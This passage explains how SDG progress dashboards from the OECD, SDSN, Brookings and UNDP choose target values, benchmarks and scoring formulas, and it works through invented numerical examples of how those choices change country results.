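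Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, count people instead. They project each country's trend to 2030, multiply it by the relevant population and compare the result with the target. A country of 100 million that is heading for 90 percent coverage will leave 10 million people behind, while a country of 5 million heading for 60 percent will leave 2 million. The second country is further from the target, but the first has five times as many people without the service. Kharas, McArthur and Rasmussen (2018) found this pattern in *How many people will the world leave behind?* The Central African Republic, Chad, South Sudan and Somalia would be furthest from the fixed targets in 2030, but many of the people left behind would be in countries such as Nigeria, India and Pakistan.

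At that time they expected 475 million people, or 6 percent of the world, to be in extreme poverty in 2030. The United Nations now expects the share to be about 9 percent, with roughly 80 percent of these people living in sub-Saharan Africa or in countries that are fragile or affected by conflict. Part of the increase comes from the World Bank raising the poverty line since 2018. *How is the world doing on the SDGs?*, the 2024 Brookings paper, estimates that missing the health and road safety targets will result in more than 34 million additional deaths from 2024 through 2030. The 2018 paper's figure was about 44 million, but the two totals aren't comparable because the researchers have changed the definition.

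These counts show the scale that percentages hide, but they do not identify the excluded group. In 2018 the Brookings researchers could not estimate how many people in extreme poverty were children, or tell whether a problem was concentrated among disabled people, indigenous people or an ethnic group. In the invented country above, their method would find the same number of people without water whether or not those people belonged to the minority. Only statistics broken down by group can show the difference, and the United Nations still lists these among the gaps in its data.

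### When nearly everyone has the minimum

Universal targets work best when many people lack what is being measured. Electricity now reaches 92 percent of the world's population, and practically everyone in most rich countries. If every OECD country scores close to 100 on an indicator, that indicator cannot help rank them, and including it makes differences on other indicators look smaller. For example, if a goal has four indicators and two countries both score 100 on three of them, a 20-point difference on the fourth becomes a 5-point difference in their average for the goal.

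Changes among the worst-off people in a rich society also become hard to see. An indicator of severe deprivation might score 100 when nobody is severely deprived and 0 when 40 percent of the population is (an invented figure). If the share rose from 1 to 3 percent, the score would fall from 97.5 to 92.5. Most readers would still consider 92.5 a very good result, though three times as many people would be severely deprived.

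The data are also worst for the last few percent. Kharas and colleagues use undernourishment figures that do not go below 2.5 percent, so they have to count a country at that level as having reached zero. In a country of 50 million, that could leave 1.25 million undernourished people out of the count. For extreme poverty, they treat 3 percent as success for a single country, though their global totals still count everybody.

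Scores clustered near 100 may correctly show that almost everyone has the minimum, so they are no reason to lower or drop the target. But a dashboard meant to show rich countries what remains to be done also needs something more demanding. The SDSN's extra indicators for OECD countries can help. Another option is to raise the minimum. The World Bank's data, for instance, distinguish basic drinking water services from safely managed ones, and a country with full basic coverage can still fall well short of the stricter safely managed standard. Somebody then has to decide how safe the water must be, because a target of universal access doesn't set that standard.

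## Using expert and treaty thresholds as the target

An expert threshold is a target value taken from scientific advice, an international agreement or established good practice, rather than from the goals themselves. Many of these values already exist. For example, the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes limits for contaminants in drinking water that a dashboard could adopt. Like a universal target, an expert threshold doesn't depend on how well any country is doing. But the body that set it can revise it, which immediately changes every country's distance from the target.

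### What the two organisations accept

The OECD used such thresholds for 21 indicators in 2019. It defines them broadly, accepting "other established frameworks" and "shared aspirations" as well as formal agreements. The WHO's limit on fine particles in the air is based on health research, while the International Renewable Energy Agency's aim of doubling the share of renewables is closer to a plan. OECD members' distances from these values also vary more than their distances from the values in the UN text.

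Doubling is an awkward standard for single countries, since one already above 50 percent can't double its share. In the Sustainable Development Report's *Methods Summary and Data Tables* (2022), the SDSN instead sets the target value for renewables at 51 percent of primary energy, the average of the three best OECD performers.

The SDSN's stated rule is stricter for targets taken from outside the goals, which must be science-based and which the world must achieve by 2030 or later. Its examples include zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and sustainable management of all fisheries. In practice, it applies the category more loosely. The 2022 tables use the label "technical optimum" for the zero targets for emissions and for fish caught from overexploited or collapsed stocks. About two dozen indicators have this label, including some whose targets are sensible but have little to do with science,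 such as zero for the pay gap between women and men and 100 percent for the share of adults with a bank account.

The SDSN also relaxes these values when it assigns colours. In 2022 a country could take a quarter of its catch from overexploited or collapsed stocks, or emit 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, and still be rated green on the relevant indicator.

### Fine particles at 10 and at 5

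Target 11.6 calls on countries to reduce the environmental impact of their cities, with special attention to air quality, but sets no pollution level. The UN's indicator, as WHO (2023) defines it, is the yearly average concentration of particles under 2.5 microns across, weighted by where a country's urban population lives. Particles this small can get deep into the lungs. The indicator and all concentrations below are in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

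In 2019 the OECD set the target value at 10, which was then the WHO's guideline. In September 2021 the WHO halved the guideline to 5. Data-Driven Lab's *Air Pollution* lists the old guideline of 10 among the WHO's interim targets, along with 15, 25 and 35.

Take a country at 9 (an invented figure). Its distance from the target value is:

with the old guideline: 9 − 10 = −1 (target met)

with the new guideline: 9 − 5 = 4

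The country used to meet the target and now has to cut its pollution by 44 percent to do so, though its air hasn't changed. If its pollution had fallen from 12 to 9 and the dashboard had switched guidelines in between, its distance from the target would have doubled from 2 to 4 even though its air became a quarter cleaner. Rescoring the earlier years with the new value fixes this. The SDSN does this each year for its whole series, using the latest indicators and methods, and warns readers not to compare scores between editions.

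It isn't clear whether the OECD has moved to 5. It drew the data for its 2022 edition in October 2021, about a month after the WHO's announcement. In that edition, OECD members were on average 0.49 standard deviations from target 11.6, just within the 0.5 limit for counting as close to being met. If the OECD was still using 10 for particles, then after a switch to 5 the target would probably no longer count as close to being met.

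The SDSN's target for PM2.5 is 6.3, the average of the best performers, according to the Sustainable Development Report's *Annual mean concentration of PM2.5* (2026). It was also 6.3 in 2022. Using the best performers is odd, because the SDSN's own rule ranks science above them. This may be because the rule covers only targets with a deadline, and a health guideline has none. With the target at 6.3, a country at 6 gets a full score although its air is worse than the WHO recommends. A separate edition for American states, described in the SDG Index's *Air pollution*, uses 4.94, the average of the OECD's top five.

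| Target value | Basis | Country at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | WHO guideline until 2021, used by the OECD in 2019 | Met |
| 6.3 | Average of best performers, used by the SDSN in 2026 | 2.7 above |
| 5 | WHO guideline since 2021 | 4 above |
| 4.94 | Average of the OECD's top five, used for US states | 4.06 above |

How much a revision matters depends on how the dashboard presents the result. On the SDSN's 2022 scale, where a concentration of 87 scored 0, the country at 9 would get about 97 out of 100. With a target value of 5, it would get about 95. Readers would hardly notice that difference, but a change from "met" to "not met" could make the news. The SDSN's colours also change abruptly at a threshold. The limit for green in 2022 was 10, so the country was green, but a limit of 5 would have made it yellow or worse.

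### Measured harm and chosen ambition

The WHO bases its guideline on research into harm. Epidemiologists compare death rates among people who breathe more and less polluted air. If they find that people exposed to a concentration of 7 die earlier than people exposed to 5, a limit of 10 is too lax, however many countries meet it. New findings of this kind justify lowering the limit, while evidence that earlier studies mistook the effects of smoking or poverty for those of particles would justify raising it.

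The difficulty of meeting a limit is not evidence about harm. Data-Driven Lab reports that more than 99 percent of the world's people live where the air is unsafe. That is a good reason to give governments time and interim targets, but it doesn't make the air any safer. Even a limit based on harm involves a choice. If harm falls steadily as air gets cleaner but never reaches zero, research can estimate the harm at each pollution level, but somebody has to decide which level to set as the limit.

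Doubling the share of renewables is an ambition. No measurement could show that doubling is the wrong target, because nothing in particular happens when a country's share reaches twice its starting level. The target might instead change because cheaper solar panels make faster growth feasible, or because most countries reach it early. A new agreement would also be reason enough by itself. A statistician who raises the target without a new agreement is substituting a personal aspiration for the shared one.

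Many thresholds combine the two. Governments, with scientific advice, chose the temperature limits in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Climate scientists then worked out when emissions would have to reach zero. New evidence on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide could therefore move the 2050 date, but it couldn't settle whether a government should accept 2°C of warming instead of 1.5°C. Similarly, Target 14.4 on fisheries refers to the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support indefinitely. Biologists can estimate that yield for each stock, but requiring every stock to meet the standard is a decision, though an easy one to defend.

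The OECD and the SDSN each group limits based on measured harm with targets chosen as ambitions. Separating the two would help readers, because a country needs better data to dispute a harm-based limit but can dispute an ambition without any.

### A treaty stricter than the goals

The OECD looks in the UN text first, so it may use a weak official number instead of a stronger one from outside. In its 2022 edition, the OECD cites climate as an area where official ambition is particularly low. The Paris Agreement came into force more than a year after governments agreed the goals, and the OECD concludes that the climate targets, most of them under Goal 13, fall short of the treaty.

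This affects the results. OECD countries appear closer to their targets on most environmental goals than on other subjects, and the OECD gives low ambition as one reason, along with missing data and the fact that much of the damage has yet to appear. A reader could easily take those short distances as good news. (Even so, the OECD did not class any target under Goal 13 as close to being met.)

One solution would be to use the stricter threshold when the same governments have accepted both. The OECD keeps to the UN text because it wants its study to reflect the ambition that UN members agreed to in the 2030 Agenda. This is a fair way to check whether governments have kept a particular promise, but a poor way to tell the public how the climate is doing. A dashboard could avoid the conflict by showing the distance to both thresholds.

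### Values for 2030 and 2050

Van Vuuren, Zimm and colleagues (2022) tried to choose target values for all 17 goals from agreements and science where possible. Their paper, *Defining a sustainable development target space for 2030 and 2050*, sets out a short list of targets for computer simulations of how the world might meet every goal at once. About 60 scientists from The World in 2050, a research initiative, helped to draw up the list.

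They first required each indicator to matter to society, fit the science, remain useful after 2030 and be measurable, easy to understand and responsive to policy. They wanted no more than two or three per goal and preferred end results to the means of achieving them. This left 36 targets. They looked for target values first in the 2030 Agenda and other agreements, then in the scientific literature. If neither gave a value, they used the results of leading countries or a value that followed from the goals' basic principles, such as zero hunger.

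| Indicator | Around 2015 | 2030 | 2050 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths before age 5, per 1,000 births | 43 | 25 | 12 | UN text, then about half |
| Lower secondary completion | 76.7% | 80% | 100% | UN text, postponed |
| Nitrogen fixed by industry and crops, million tonnes a year | 150 | 62 | 62 | Research on environmental limits |
| Greenhouse gas emissions, billion tonnes a year | 55 | Below 27–40 | Below 7–18 | Paris Agreement and climate models |
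| People on less than half the median income | 20% | 15% | 10% | Calculated from a level of inequality |
| Municipal waste recovered | 34% (OECD) | 59% | None | Top five countries |

The UN text calls for universal secondary schooling by 2030, but van Vuuren and colleagues considered full completion of even the lower secondary years "practically impossible" by then, so they set their target at 80 percent. The SDSN instead keeps the universal target however late countries will be. The lower figure makes sense for modellers, since a simulation that has to meet an impossible target won't produce a usable plan. On a dashboard, it would give a country a full score even if a fifth of its children didn't finish lower secondary school.

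For relative poverty, science offered no number, so they derived one from the Gini index, which measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 100. The most equal countries are at about 25, and between 15 and 20 percent of countries with data are below 30. They chose 30 as ambitious but realistic and assumed that incomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If σ is the width of that curve and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z, then

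Gini ÷ 100 = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1

share below half the median = Φ(−ln 2 / σ)

A Gini of 30 gives σ ≈ 0.545, and the second line gives about 0.10, or 10 percent of people. The mathematics is sound, but the result has no more scientific basis than the choice of 30, which is based on what a minority of countries have achieved. By the same formulas, the 15 percent for 2030 corresponds to a Gini of about 36.

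For climate, the literature offered many possible targets, because different models keep warming within the same limit with different emissions in 2030. The researchers therefore had to choose a point in the range. The published paper uses the 50th percentile, the level that half of the modelled pathways stay below. An earlier preprint, van Vuuren, Zimm and colleagues' *Defining a Sustainable Development Target Space for 2030 and 2050*, used the more lenient 75th percentile, which gave 31–45 billion tonnes for 2030 instead of 27–40. The choice of percentile can thus move a target by 4 or 5 billion tonnes without any change in the climate. The researchers also declined to divide the global figure among countries, because that involves political choices, so a national dashboard couldn't use it as it stands.

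Their target for city air shows how a borrowed threshold can end up differing from its source. They want the share of people exposed to a yearly average above 25 micrograms to fall from 65 percent to 20 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2050. The 25 comes from a WHO guideline for a single day, although it also matched the EU's limit for a yearly average. It is five times the WHO's current yearly guideline, published a few months before the paper, yet a country whose whole population breathed air averaging 24 micrograms would meet the target.

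Some of the remaining values are little more than placeholders. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that setting a value for obesity is difficult because it is so closely tied to lifestyle, yet they list zero obese people by 2030, when there were 636 million in 2010. They also say they could not yet provide a value for deaths in conflict, but their table lists zero. For equality before the law and equal access to political decision-making, they want every country to score above 0.9 on indices whose global averages were 0.69 and 0.63. They know of no model-based threshold for either index. Human influence over AI-run systems is also about who has a say, and it may well lack such a threshold too.

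## Using the best performers as the target

When no treaty, expert body or principle supplies a number, statisticians can compute a target value from the leading countries' results, which is called a best-performer benchmark. In 2019 the OECD used these benchmarks for 36 of the 109 indicators it scored. The SDSN has relied on them more heavily. *SDG Index and Dashboards* (Lafortune, Fuller and colleagues, 2018) reports that 44 percent of the target values for the index's worldwide indicators came from top performers and only 12 percent from numbers in the UN text.

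### Both rules on the same data

The OECD uses the 90th percentile of its members in 2010. The SDSN uses the average of the top five performers in the world. In its 2018 and 2020 editions, it used the average of the top three OECD members for indicators that it tracks only in OECD countries.

Suppose eleven countries measure the share of adults who took a training course in the past year, and the results are 20, 24, 28, 30, 32, 35, 38, 40, 44, 50 and 70 percent (all invented). To find the 90th percentile, a statistician lines the countries up from lowest to highest and goes nine-tenths of the way along. (There are several slightly different formulas for this.)

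OECD's rule: position = 1 + 0.9 × (11 − 1) = 10, and the tenth country is at 50

SDSN's rule: (70 + 50 + 44 + 40 + 38) ÷ 5 = 48.4

The country in the middle, at 35, is 15 points short under the OECD's rule and 13.4 under the SDSN's. The two rules are close here, but they react differently when the data change:

| Change to the data | OECD's rule | SDSN's rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 48.4 |
| The leader is at 95 instead of 70 | 50 | 53.4 |
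| Eleven more countries join, with the same results | 50 | 56.8 |
| Only the six lowest countries count as peers | 33.5 | 29.8 |

The 90th percentile doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is, whereas an average of the top five rises by a fifth of any gain the leader makes. This matters when one country's figure is extreme or wrong. In the SDSN's 2018 data, one country had a cereal yield of 24.7 tonnes per hectare, when the average was 3.5. The 2020 edition of the Sustainable Development Report therefore excludes outliers from the top-five average for cereals.

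Doubling the group raised the SDSN's target by more than 8 points, even though countries were doing no better, because five countries are almost half of a group of eleven but less than a quarter of a group of 22. Among the UN's 193 members, the top five are the best 2.6 percent, while the 90th percentile is at about 20th place. The SDSN's rule is therefore usually much stricter than the 90th percentile on worldwide data, although it was slightly more lenient on the eleven invented countries.

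Under the OECD's rule, the target also depends on how many members publish data. With all 36 members, the 90th percentile is halfway between fourth and fifth place. With 20 members, the fewest the OECD accepts, it is at about third place. If the 16 missing members are all poor performers, their missing data makes the target harder for the other 20. In 2019, 26 of the OECD's 132 indicators covered fewer than 30 members.

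The choice of peers can matter more than the choice of rule. The country at 35 percent is well short of the target when compared with all eleven countries, but when compared with only the six lowest, it is the leader and has met the target under both rules. The choice of peers also explains why the SDSN's target for fine particles in the air is 6.3 for the world but 4.94 for American states, as the lower target comes from OECD countries alone.

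### Frozen and recalculated benchmarks

Leading countries also change over time. A frozen benchmark keeps the leaders' value from one past year, while a recalculated benchmark uses newer data. Suppose the benchmark was 50 percent in 2010, when a country was at 35 percent. Ten years later, the country is at 43 percent, and the leaders' results would give a benchmark of 60 percent. The country's gap has shrunk from 15 to 7 percentage points against the frozen benchmark, but it has grown to 17 against the recalculated one.

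distance in 2010: 50 − 35 = 15

distance in 2020, frozen benchmark: 50 − 43 = 7

distance in 2020, recalculated benchmark: 60 − 43 = 17

The country has more than halved its distance from the frozen benchmark but has fallen further behind the recalculated one. Both results are correct. A frozen benchmark is better for judging whether a country has improved, and a recalculated one is better for judging whether it has kept up with the best performers.

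A frozen benchmark gets easier to meet as countries improve. The OECD's target values for 2030 are levels that about a tenth of its members had already beaten 20 years earlier. A recalculated benchmark stays demanding as long as the leaders keep improving, but it drops when they get worse. If human influence over AI-run systems declined in every society, a recalculated benchmark could hide the loss.

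It isn't clear whether the OECD kept 2010 as the base year in its 2022 edition. Colombia and Costa Rica had joined by then, so the benchmark for some indicators could have shifted slightly even with the same base year.

The SDSN's rule doesn't specify a year for the average, and its published lists of target values show that it mostly keeps the same averages from one edition to the next. For the first 13 goals, about 40 best-performer values appear in both the 2018 and 2020 lists, and about 30 of them are identical. The target for fine particles was 6.3 in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2026.

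Some targets stayed the same even when the data behind them changed. The target for PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, was 525.6 points in both the 2018 and 2020 lists, although the 2020 edition used results from a new round of tests. The target for higher education stayed at 52.2 percent, although the measure changed from the share of people aged 25 to 64 with a degree or similar qualification to the share of those aged 25 to 34. The 2020 list describes 52.2 as the average of the three best OECD performers, but this was probably no longer true, because younger adults in rich countries are generally more likely to have a degree.

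Lafortune and colleagues call the targets "invariant" and say that the index measures a country's absolute performance, not its performance relative to others. That is a reasonable description of a frozen benchmark, which comes from other countries' results but no longer changes with them. Readers could check the description more easily if the SDSN published the year it calculated each value.

Four of the values did change substantially between the two lists:

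| Indicator | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cereal yield, tonnes per hectare | 8.6 | 7 |
| Quality of transport infrastructure, 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Journal articles per 1,000 people | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Average score of a country's top three universities, 0 to 100 | 91 | 50 |

All four targets became easier, but we would expect them to become harder if the SDSN were keeping up with improvements in the leading countries. The 2020 list includes a reason only for the cereals change. The drop for universities is too large to come from new data alone, because the leading countries' universities can't have become that much worse in two years.

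Because of such changes, scores from different editions are not comparable. A country whose top universities averaged 45 would have scored about 49 on that indicator in 2018 and 90 in 2020, even if its universities had not changed. (An average of zero scored 0 in both years.) The SDSN's recomputed series avoid this problem because each uses one edition's methods throughout. In 2026 Sachs and colleagues published past rankings recomputed in this way for the first time.

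### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has switched between observed and fixed values several times. Since 1990 it has published the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Each component runs from 0 to 1 between two values known as goalposts:

component = (country's value − lower goalpost) ÷ (upper goalpost − lower goalpost)

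| Edition | Goalposts for life expectancy, in years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | About 42 and 78 | Lowest and highest countries |
| 1994 | 25 and 85 | Both fixed |
| 2010 | 20 and 83.2 | Lower fixed, upper the highest on record since 1980 |
| 2014 | 20 and 85 | Both fixed |

With the original goalposts, a country with a life expectancy of 60 years would score (60 − 42) ÷ (78 − 42) = 0.50. If its life expectancy rose to 61 while the top country's rose to 82, its score would fall to (61 − 42) ÷ (82 − 42) = 0.475, even though its people were living longer. To prevent this, the UNDP set fixed goalposts in 1994, using extreme values that countries had recorded in recent decades or might reach in the coming ones.

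In 2010 the UNDP went back to an observed upper goalpost. Lafortune and colleagues note that it also replaced the ordinary average of the three components with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. With a geometric mean, raising an upper goalpost lowers every country's overall score by the same percentage, so a score that is twice another remains twice as high. The UNDP therefore reasoned that the choice of maximum would not affect relative comparisons. The scores themselves still depended on the leader, and in the 2011 edition the upper goalpost for life expectancy was already 83.4.

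The UNDP returned to fixed upper goalposts in 2014 and described them as aspirational. For income it chose $75,000 per person, citing research that found little gain in well-being above that level. That research studied household incomes in the United States, whereas the index uses national income per person, so it supports the figure less than it appears to. Fixed goalposts can also become outdated. Life expectancy in Hong Kong has since passed the goalpost of 85 years, and the extra months don't raise its score.

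### Whether other countries can do the same

The usual argument for a best-performer benchmark is that some country has already achieved it, so it must be possible. This is an advantage over a universal target that many countries have no chance of meeting by 2030. Because the benchmark is the average of the top five, at least one country must have met it, unless the leader's figure is a mistake.

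Some countries may be unable to reach the best performers' level, or may not want to reach it in the same way. The SDSN's target for electronic waste is 0.2 kg per person a year, while the average country in its 2018 data produced 7.5 kg. The countries that produce the least are probably places where most people can't afford many electronics. The target for obesity is 2.8 percent of adults, but in Lafortune and colleagues' figures, countries with little obesity tend to have more stunted children (a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A government could learn something about diet from these countries without wanting to copy their poverty.

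The same problem affects whole goals. In the 2018 results, countries with high scores for responsible consumption and production tended to have low scores for health (−0.69) and for industry and innovation (−0.78). Different countries lead on electronic waste and on research spending, and perhaps no country could match both. Each target value has been achieved somewhere, but no country has achieved them all. Even Finland, which leads the 2026 index, scores only 87.4.

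Choosing similar countries as peers makes the argument stronger. The OECD assumes that its members have enough in common to be compared, which is more plausible than assuming the same of all countries. But its members differ greatly. In 90 percent of them, fewer than 2.6 people per 100,000 need treatment for neglected tropical diseases, while in Mexico the figure is 1,300. A richer or cooler country's success against these diseases may be weak evidence of what Mexico can do by 2030.

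### Whether the leaders have done enough

A target based on the best performers can be achievable and still too low. In the SDSN's 2018 and 2020 lists, the target for women's share of science and engineering graduates is 38.1 percent, the average of the three best OECD performers. A country at that level gets a full score even though men still outnumber women among these graduates by more than three to two. The same lists set the target for women's share of seats in parliament at 50 percent, a value the SDSN takes from the goals. It is hard to justify the difference between the two targets except by their sources.

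The SDSN's treatment of financial secrecy in 2018 was stranger, because the target was easier to reach than a green rating. On a scale where 0 is best and 100 is worst, the target value was 42.7, but a country needed 40 or less for green. The best OECD country, at 41.8, therefore had a full score on the indicator, yet neither it nor any other OECD country met the SDSN's own standard for green.

The countries that lead overall have the same problem. Finland, Sweden and Denmark regularly top the index, but IISD reports that even they struggle with multiple targets, and that unsustainable consumption causes much of the harm they do abroad. If all the leading countries share a failing, a country can have that failing and still meet a benchmark based on their results. Detecting the failing requires a standard from outside the group, such as the WHO's limit on fine particles.

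### How hard these targets are to reach

In the OECD's results, the median distance to target is largest for targets based on the best performers, at 1.1 standard deviations (measured across OECD countries), compared with 0.9 for targets from agreements and experts and 0.6 for targets from the UN text. Each figure covers different indicators, so the gaps may not mean that best-performer targets are more demanding. To isolate the effect of how targets are set, the OECD would have to apply several methods to the same indicators.

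Some of the 1.1 also follows from the arithmetic. In a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median. If members' results formed a bell curve and had not changed since 2010, the median distance would be 1.28 units for any indicator, however well or badly the members were doing. The actual figure is a little lower, perhaps because countries have improved since 2010 or because many indicators don't follow a bell curve. A distance of 1.1 units can also be trivial in practice. It may be only about one percentage point if all members have coverage between 96 and 99 percent.

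The OECD and the SDSN have set very different targets for neonatal mortality. The OECD uses the UN's limit of 12 deaths per 1,000 live births, well above its members' average of 3.41. The SDSN's target in 2018 and 2020 was 1.1, the average of the top five countries, which is 2.31 below the OECD average. Until at least 2022, the SDSN had a rule to use the top-five average when several countries had already done better than a UN target, so that those countries could still gain from improving. Its 2026 list of rules no longer includes this step.

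For neonatal mortality, the best-performer benchmark is far stricter than the UN's limit, because rich countries got below that limit long ago. For air quality, the benchmark is easier to meet than the WHO's, at 6.3 against 5, because even the leading countries have not yet reached the WHO's figure. A benchmark based on leading countries is therefore more ambitious than an official or scientific target only where those countries have already surpassed that target.

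## Converting the gap to a target into a score

Once each indicator has a target value, the OECD and the SDSN normalise the gaps to put their different units on a common scale. The OECD compares each gap with how much its members differ from one another. The SDSN instead places each country on a scale from a very poor result to the target value.

### The two formulas

The OECD measures distance in standardised units:

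d = (T − x) ÷ s

Here x is the country's value, T is the target value, and s is the standard deviation of the indicator across OECD countries, which is roughly how far a typical member is from the average. The result, d, is the country's remaining distance to the target, measured in standard deviations. As with the raw gap, T and x swap places if lower values are better, and d is zero if the country has already met the target.

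The SDSN gives each country a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (x − L) ÷ (U − L)

As before, x is the country's value. U is the upper bound, or target, and L is the lower bound. The SDSN sets L at the 2.5th percentile, so that only about one country in 40 does worse. If all 193 UN members have data, L lies between the fifth and sixth countries from the bottom. Results at L or worse score 0, and results at U or better score 100. Without the lower cap, a single very bad result could set the bottom of the scale and squeeze the other countries together near the top.

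The same formula works when lower is better, because both differences become negative. For example, a country with 9 micrograms of fine particles scores 100 × (9 − 87) ÷ (6.3 − 87), or about 97.

Take an invented country where 60 percent of people have some service and the target value is 90 percent. If the standard deviation is 12 and the lower bound is 40:

OECD distance: (90 − 60) ÷ 12 = 2.5 units

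SDSN score: 100 × (60 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 40

Both results can change while the country stays at 60 percent:

| Change | OECD distance | SDSN score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 40 |
| Standard deviation is 24 instead of 12 | 1.25 | 40 |
| Target value is 100 instead of 90 | 3.33 | 33.3 |
| Lower bound is 50 instead of 40 | 2.5 | 25 |

The OECD classes a distance of more than 1.5 units as far from the target and one between 0.5 and 1.5 as intermediate. Doubling the standard deviation therefore moves the country from "far" to "intermediate", although it is still 30 percentage points short. The OECD accepts this effect because it reasons that a wide spread suggests more scope for improvement, so a given gap is shorter relative to what countries have shown to be possible. For example, a 30-point gap is unremarkable if members range from 30 to 95 percent, but very unusual if all the others are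 between 85 and 95. However, the spread does not affect how much the gap matters to the people who lack the service.

In the table, the lower bound affects the score more than the target value does, though it gets less attention. Raising the lower bound by 10 points lowers the country's score by 15 points, while raising the target value by 10 lowers it by less than 7. The lower bound also makes scores easy to misread. The SDSN describes a country that scores 50 as halfway to the optimum, but that distance is measured from the lower bound, not from zero. This is why the invented country scores only 40 even though it has two-thirds of the coverage it needs.

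In practice, the standard deviation and the lower bound are likely to move together, because when the worst performers fall further behind, the standard deviation rises and the lower bound drops. With a lower bound of 20, the invented country would score 57 instead of 40. Under both methods, a country can appear to improve because others have got worse. If people in the worst-off countries lost most of their influence over AI-run systems, every other country might look better on a dashboard that recalculated these values.

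The two methods also treat very poor results differently. A country that raises its coverage from 20 to 38 percent scores 0 both times on the SDSN's scale, because both values are below the lower bound of 40. Its OECD distance would fall from 5.8 to 4.3 units, because that measure has no upper limit. Distances that long are rare. In the OECD's 2019 results, half were one unit or less and almost 95 percent were under three. One example of a long distance is Mexico's on neglected tropical diseases, which was also 5.8.

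### Using the spread from 2015

In 2019 the OECD used the standard deviation from the latest year with data. If the invented country had stayed at 60 percent for several years while the standard deviation rose from 12 to 24, its distance to the target would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.25 units. A reader could reasonably have concluded that it had closed half the gap.

For its 2022 edition, the OECD took the standard deviation from the year closest to 2015, when governments adopted the goals. The country would then stay at 2.5 units until its own coverage changed. The OECD probably switched for this reason, since it presents its method as a way to compare progress over time as well as between goals. This is the argument for a frozen benchmark, applied to the unit of measurement instead of the target value. A note to one figure in the 2022 edition still describes the unit as the spread in the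 most recent year, which may be wording left over from 2019.

The switch makes distances comparable over time only if the OECD measures all of them with the 2015 unit. If a distance is shorter in the 2022 edition than in the 2019 edition, the reason may be the new unit rather than progress. Averages for the OECD as a whole are even harder to compare, because the OECD weighted members by population in 2019 but equally in 2022.

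### Equal weights

The SDSN averages a country's scores on the indicators within each goal, then averages the 17 goal scores to get a single number. Every goal has the same weight. The SDSN consulted experts several times on whether some goals should count for more and found no consensus across disciplines. It calls equal weighting a normative assumption that reflects governments' commitment to treat the goals as an indivisible set.

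Weighting goals equally gives their indicators unequal weights. An indicator in a goal with four indicators makes up 1/68 of the final score, while one in a goal with ten makes up 1/170. The first has two and a half times the weight of the second because of how many usable statistics exist on each subject, not because anyone decided it deserved more.

Because the index averages about 100 indicators, it also changes little when one of them improves. If the invented country raised its coverage from 60 to 70 percent, its score on that indicator would rise from 40 to 60. If the goal has five indicators, the goal score would rise by 4 points and the index by about 0.24 points.

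The OECD also averages distances, first by target and then by goal, and weights each target equally. It does not combine the goals into one score or rank countries by such a score.

### Good results that offset bad ones

With an ordinary average, a good result on one goal makes up for a bad result on another, which statisticians call compensation. *The Unsustainable Development Index*, a 2026 preprint, sets out the arithmetic for the SDG Index. Each extra point on any goal adds 1/17 of a point to the index, so a country that loses a point on climate action and gains one on industry keeps the same score. The same one-for-one trade applies to every pair of goals, however badly the country is doing on either.

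Under equal weighting, a country can raise its score by improving on a single goal and ignoring the other 16, at least until it reaches 100 on that goal. So the SDSN isn't strictly right that equal weighting means countries have to address all the goals to improve their score. The cap at 100 limits how far a strong result on one goal can offset weak results on others, because a country gets no credit for going beyond a target. The OECD achieves the same effect by counting negative distances as zero.

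The preprint's larger claim is that the index mostly measures economic and social development. To test this, it divides the variation in countries' index scores among the 17 goals:

share of goal k = (1 ÷ 17) × Cov(Gₖ, I) ÷ Var(I)

Gₖ stands for countries' scores on goal k and I for their index scores. Var(I) measures how much the index varies between countries, and Cov(Gₖ, I) measures how much scores on the goal and the index rise and fall together. The 17 shares add up to 1, but a share can be negative if countries that do well on the goal tend to have low index scores.

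The shares for responsible consumption (Goal 12) and climate action (Goal 13) are negative. In data on 108 countries from 2000 to 2025, the score on health, industry, cities or education alone could account for more than 80 percent of the differences in the index. The scores on life below water and life on land each accounted for less than 10 percent, and this pattern barely changed over the 25 years.

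*The Unsustainable Development Index* goes too far in concluding that the SDG Index "systematically punishes" environmental goals. By the preprint's own arithmetic, a country always gains 1/17 of a point for each point it improves on climate action. The negative shares reflect which countries do well on these goals, mostly poor ones whose people consume little and which score badly on health, schooling and much else. The analysis does show that giving a goal a weight of 1/17 doesn't give it a seventeenth of the influence on the ranking. Seven or eight goals whose scores rise together with income will largely determine the order of the countries, and a goal whose scores fall as income rises will have little effect on it.

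The preprint also tests a "hard veto", under which a country can't use other goals to make up for falling below a minimum score on Goals 12 and 13. It sets the minimums at 80 and 95, based on estimates that sustainable consumption is about 2 tonnes of greenhouse gases and 6.3 tonnes of materials per person a year. The veto reverses the ranking, but this result depends on which goals get a veto. A veto on extreme poverty or child deaths would presumably return many of the new leaders to the bottom. The test is better evidence that a ranking depends on which trade-offs its makers allow than that the reversed ranking is right.

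The SDSN has had complaints of this kind for years, and its *Lessons Learned and Next Steps* (2023) lists the high ranks of rich countries first among the most frequent criticisms. Part of the SDSN's answer is that rich countries deserve their high scores on most of the goals. Some critics asked why Bhutan, known for its commitment to well-being, ranks below Finland. The SDSN replied that Bhutan did worse on 14 of the 17 goals, with 60 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births against Finland's 8, and women in 17 percent of parliamentary seats against 46 percent. Almost any set of weights would put Finland ahead on those results, unless it gave most of the weight to the other three goals.

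### The colour rule

The SDSN uses statistical techniques and expert consultations to set thresholds for each indicator, which divide countries into green, yellow, orange and red. Its dashboards then colour each goal according to the two indicators on which the country does worst, rather than an average. The goal is red only if both are red and green only if both are green.

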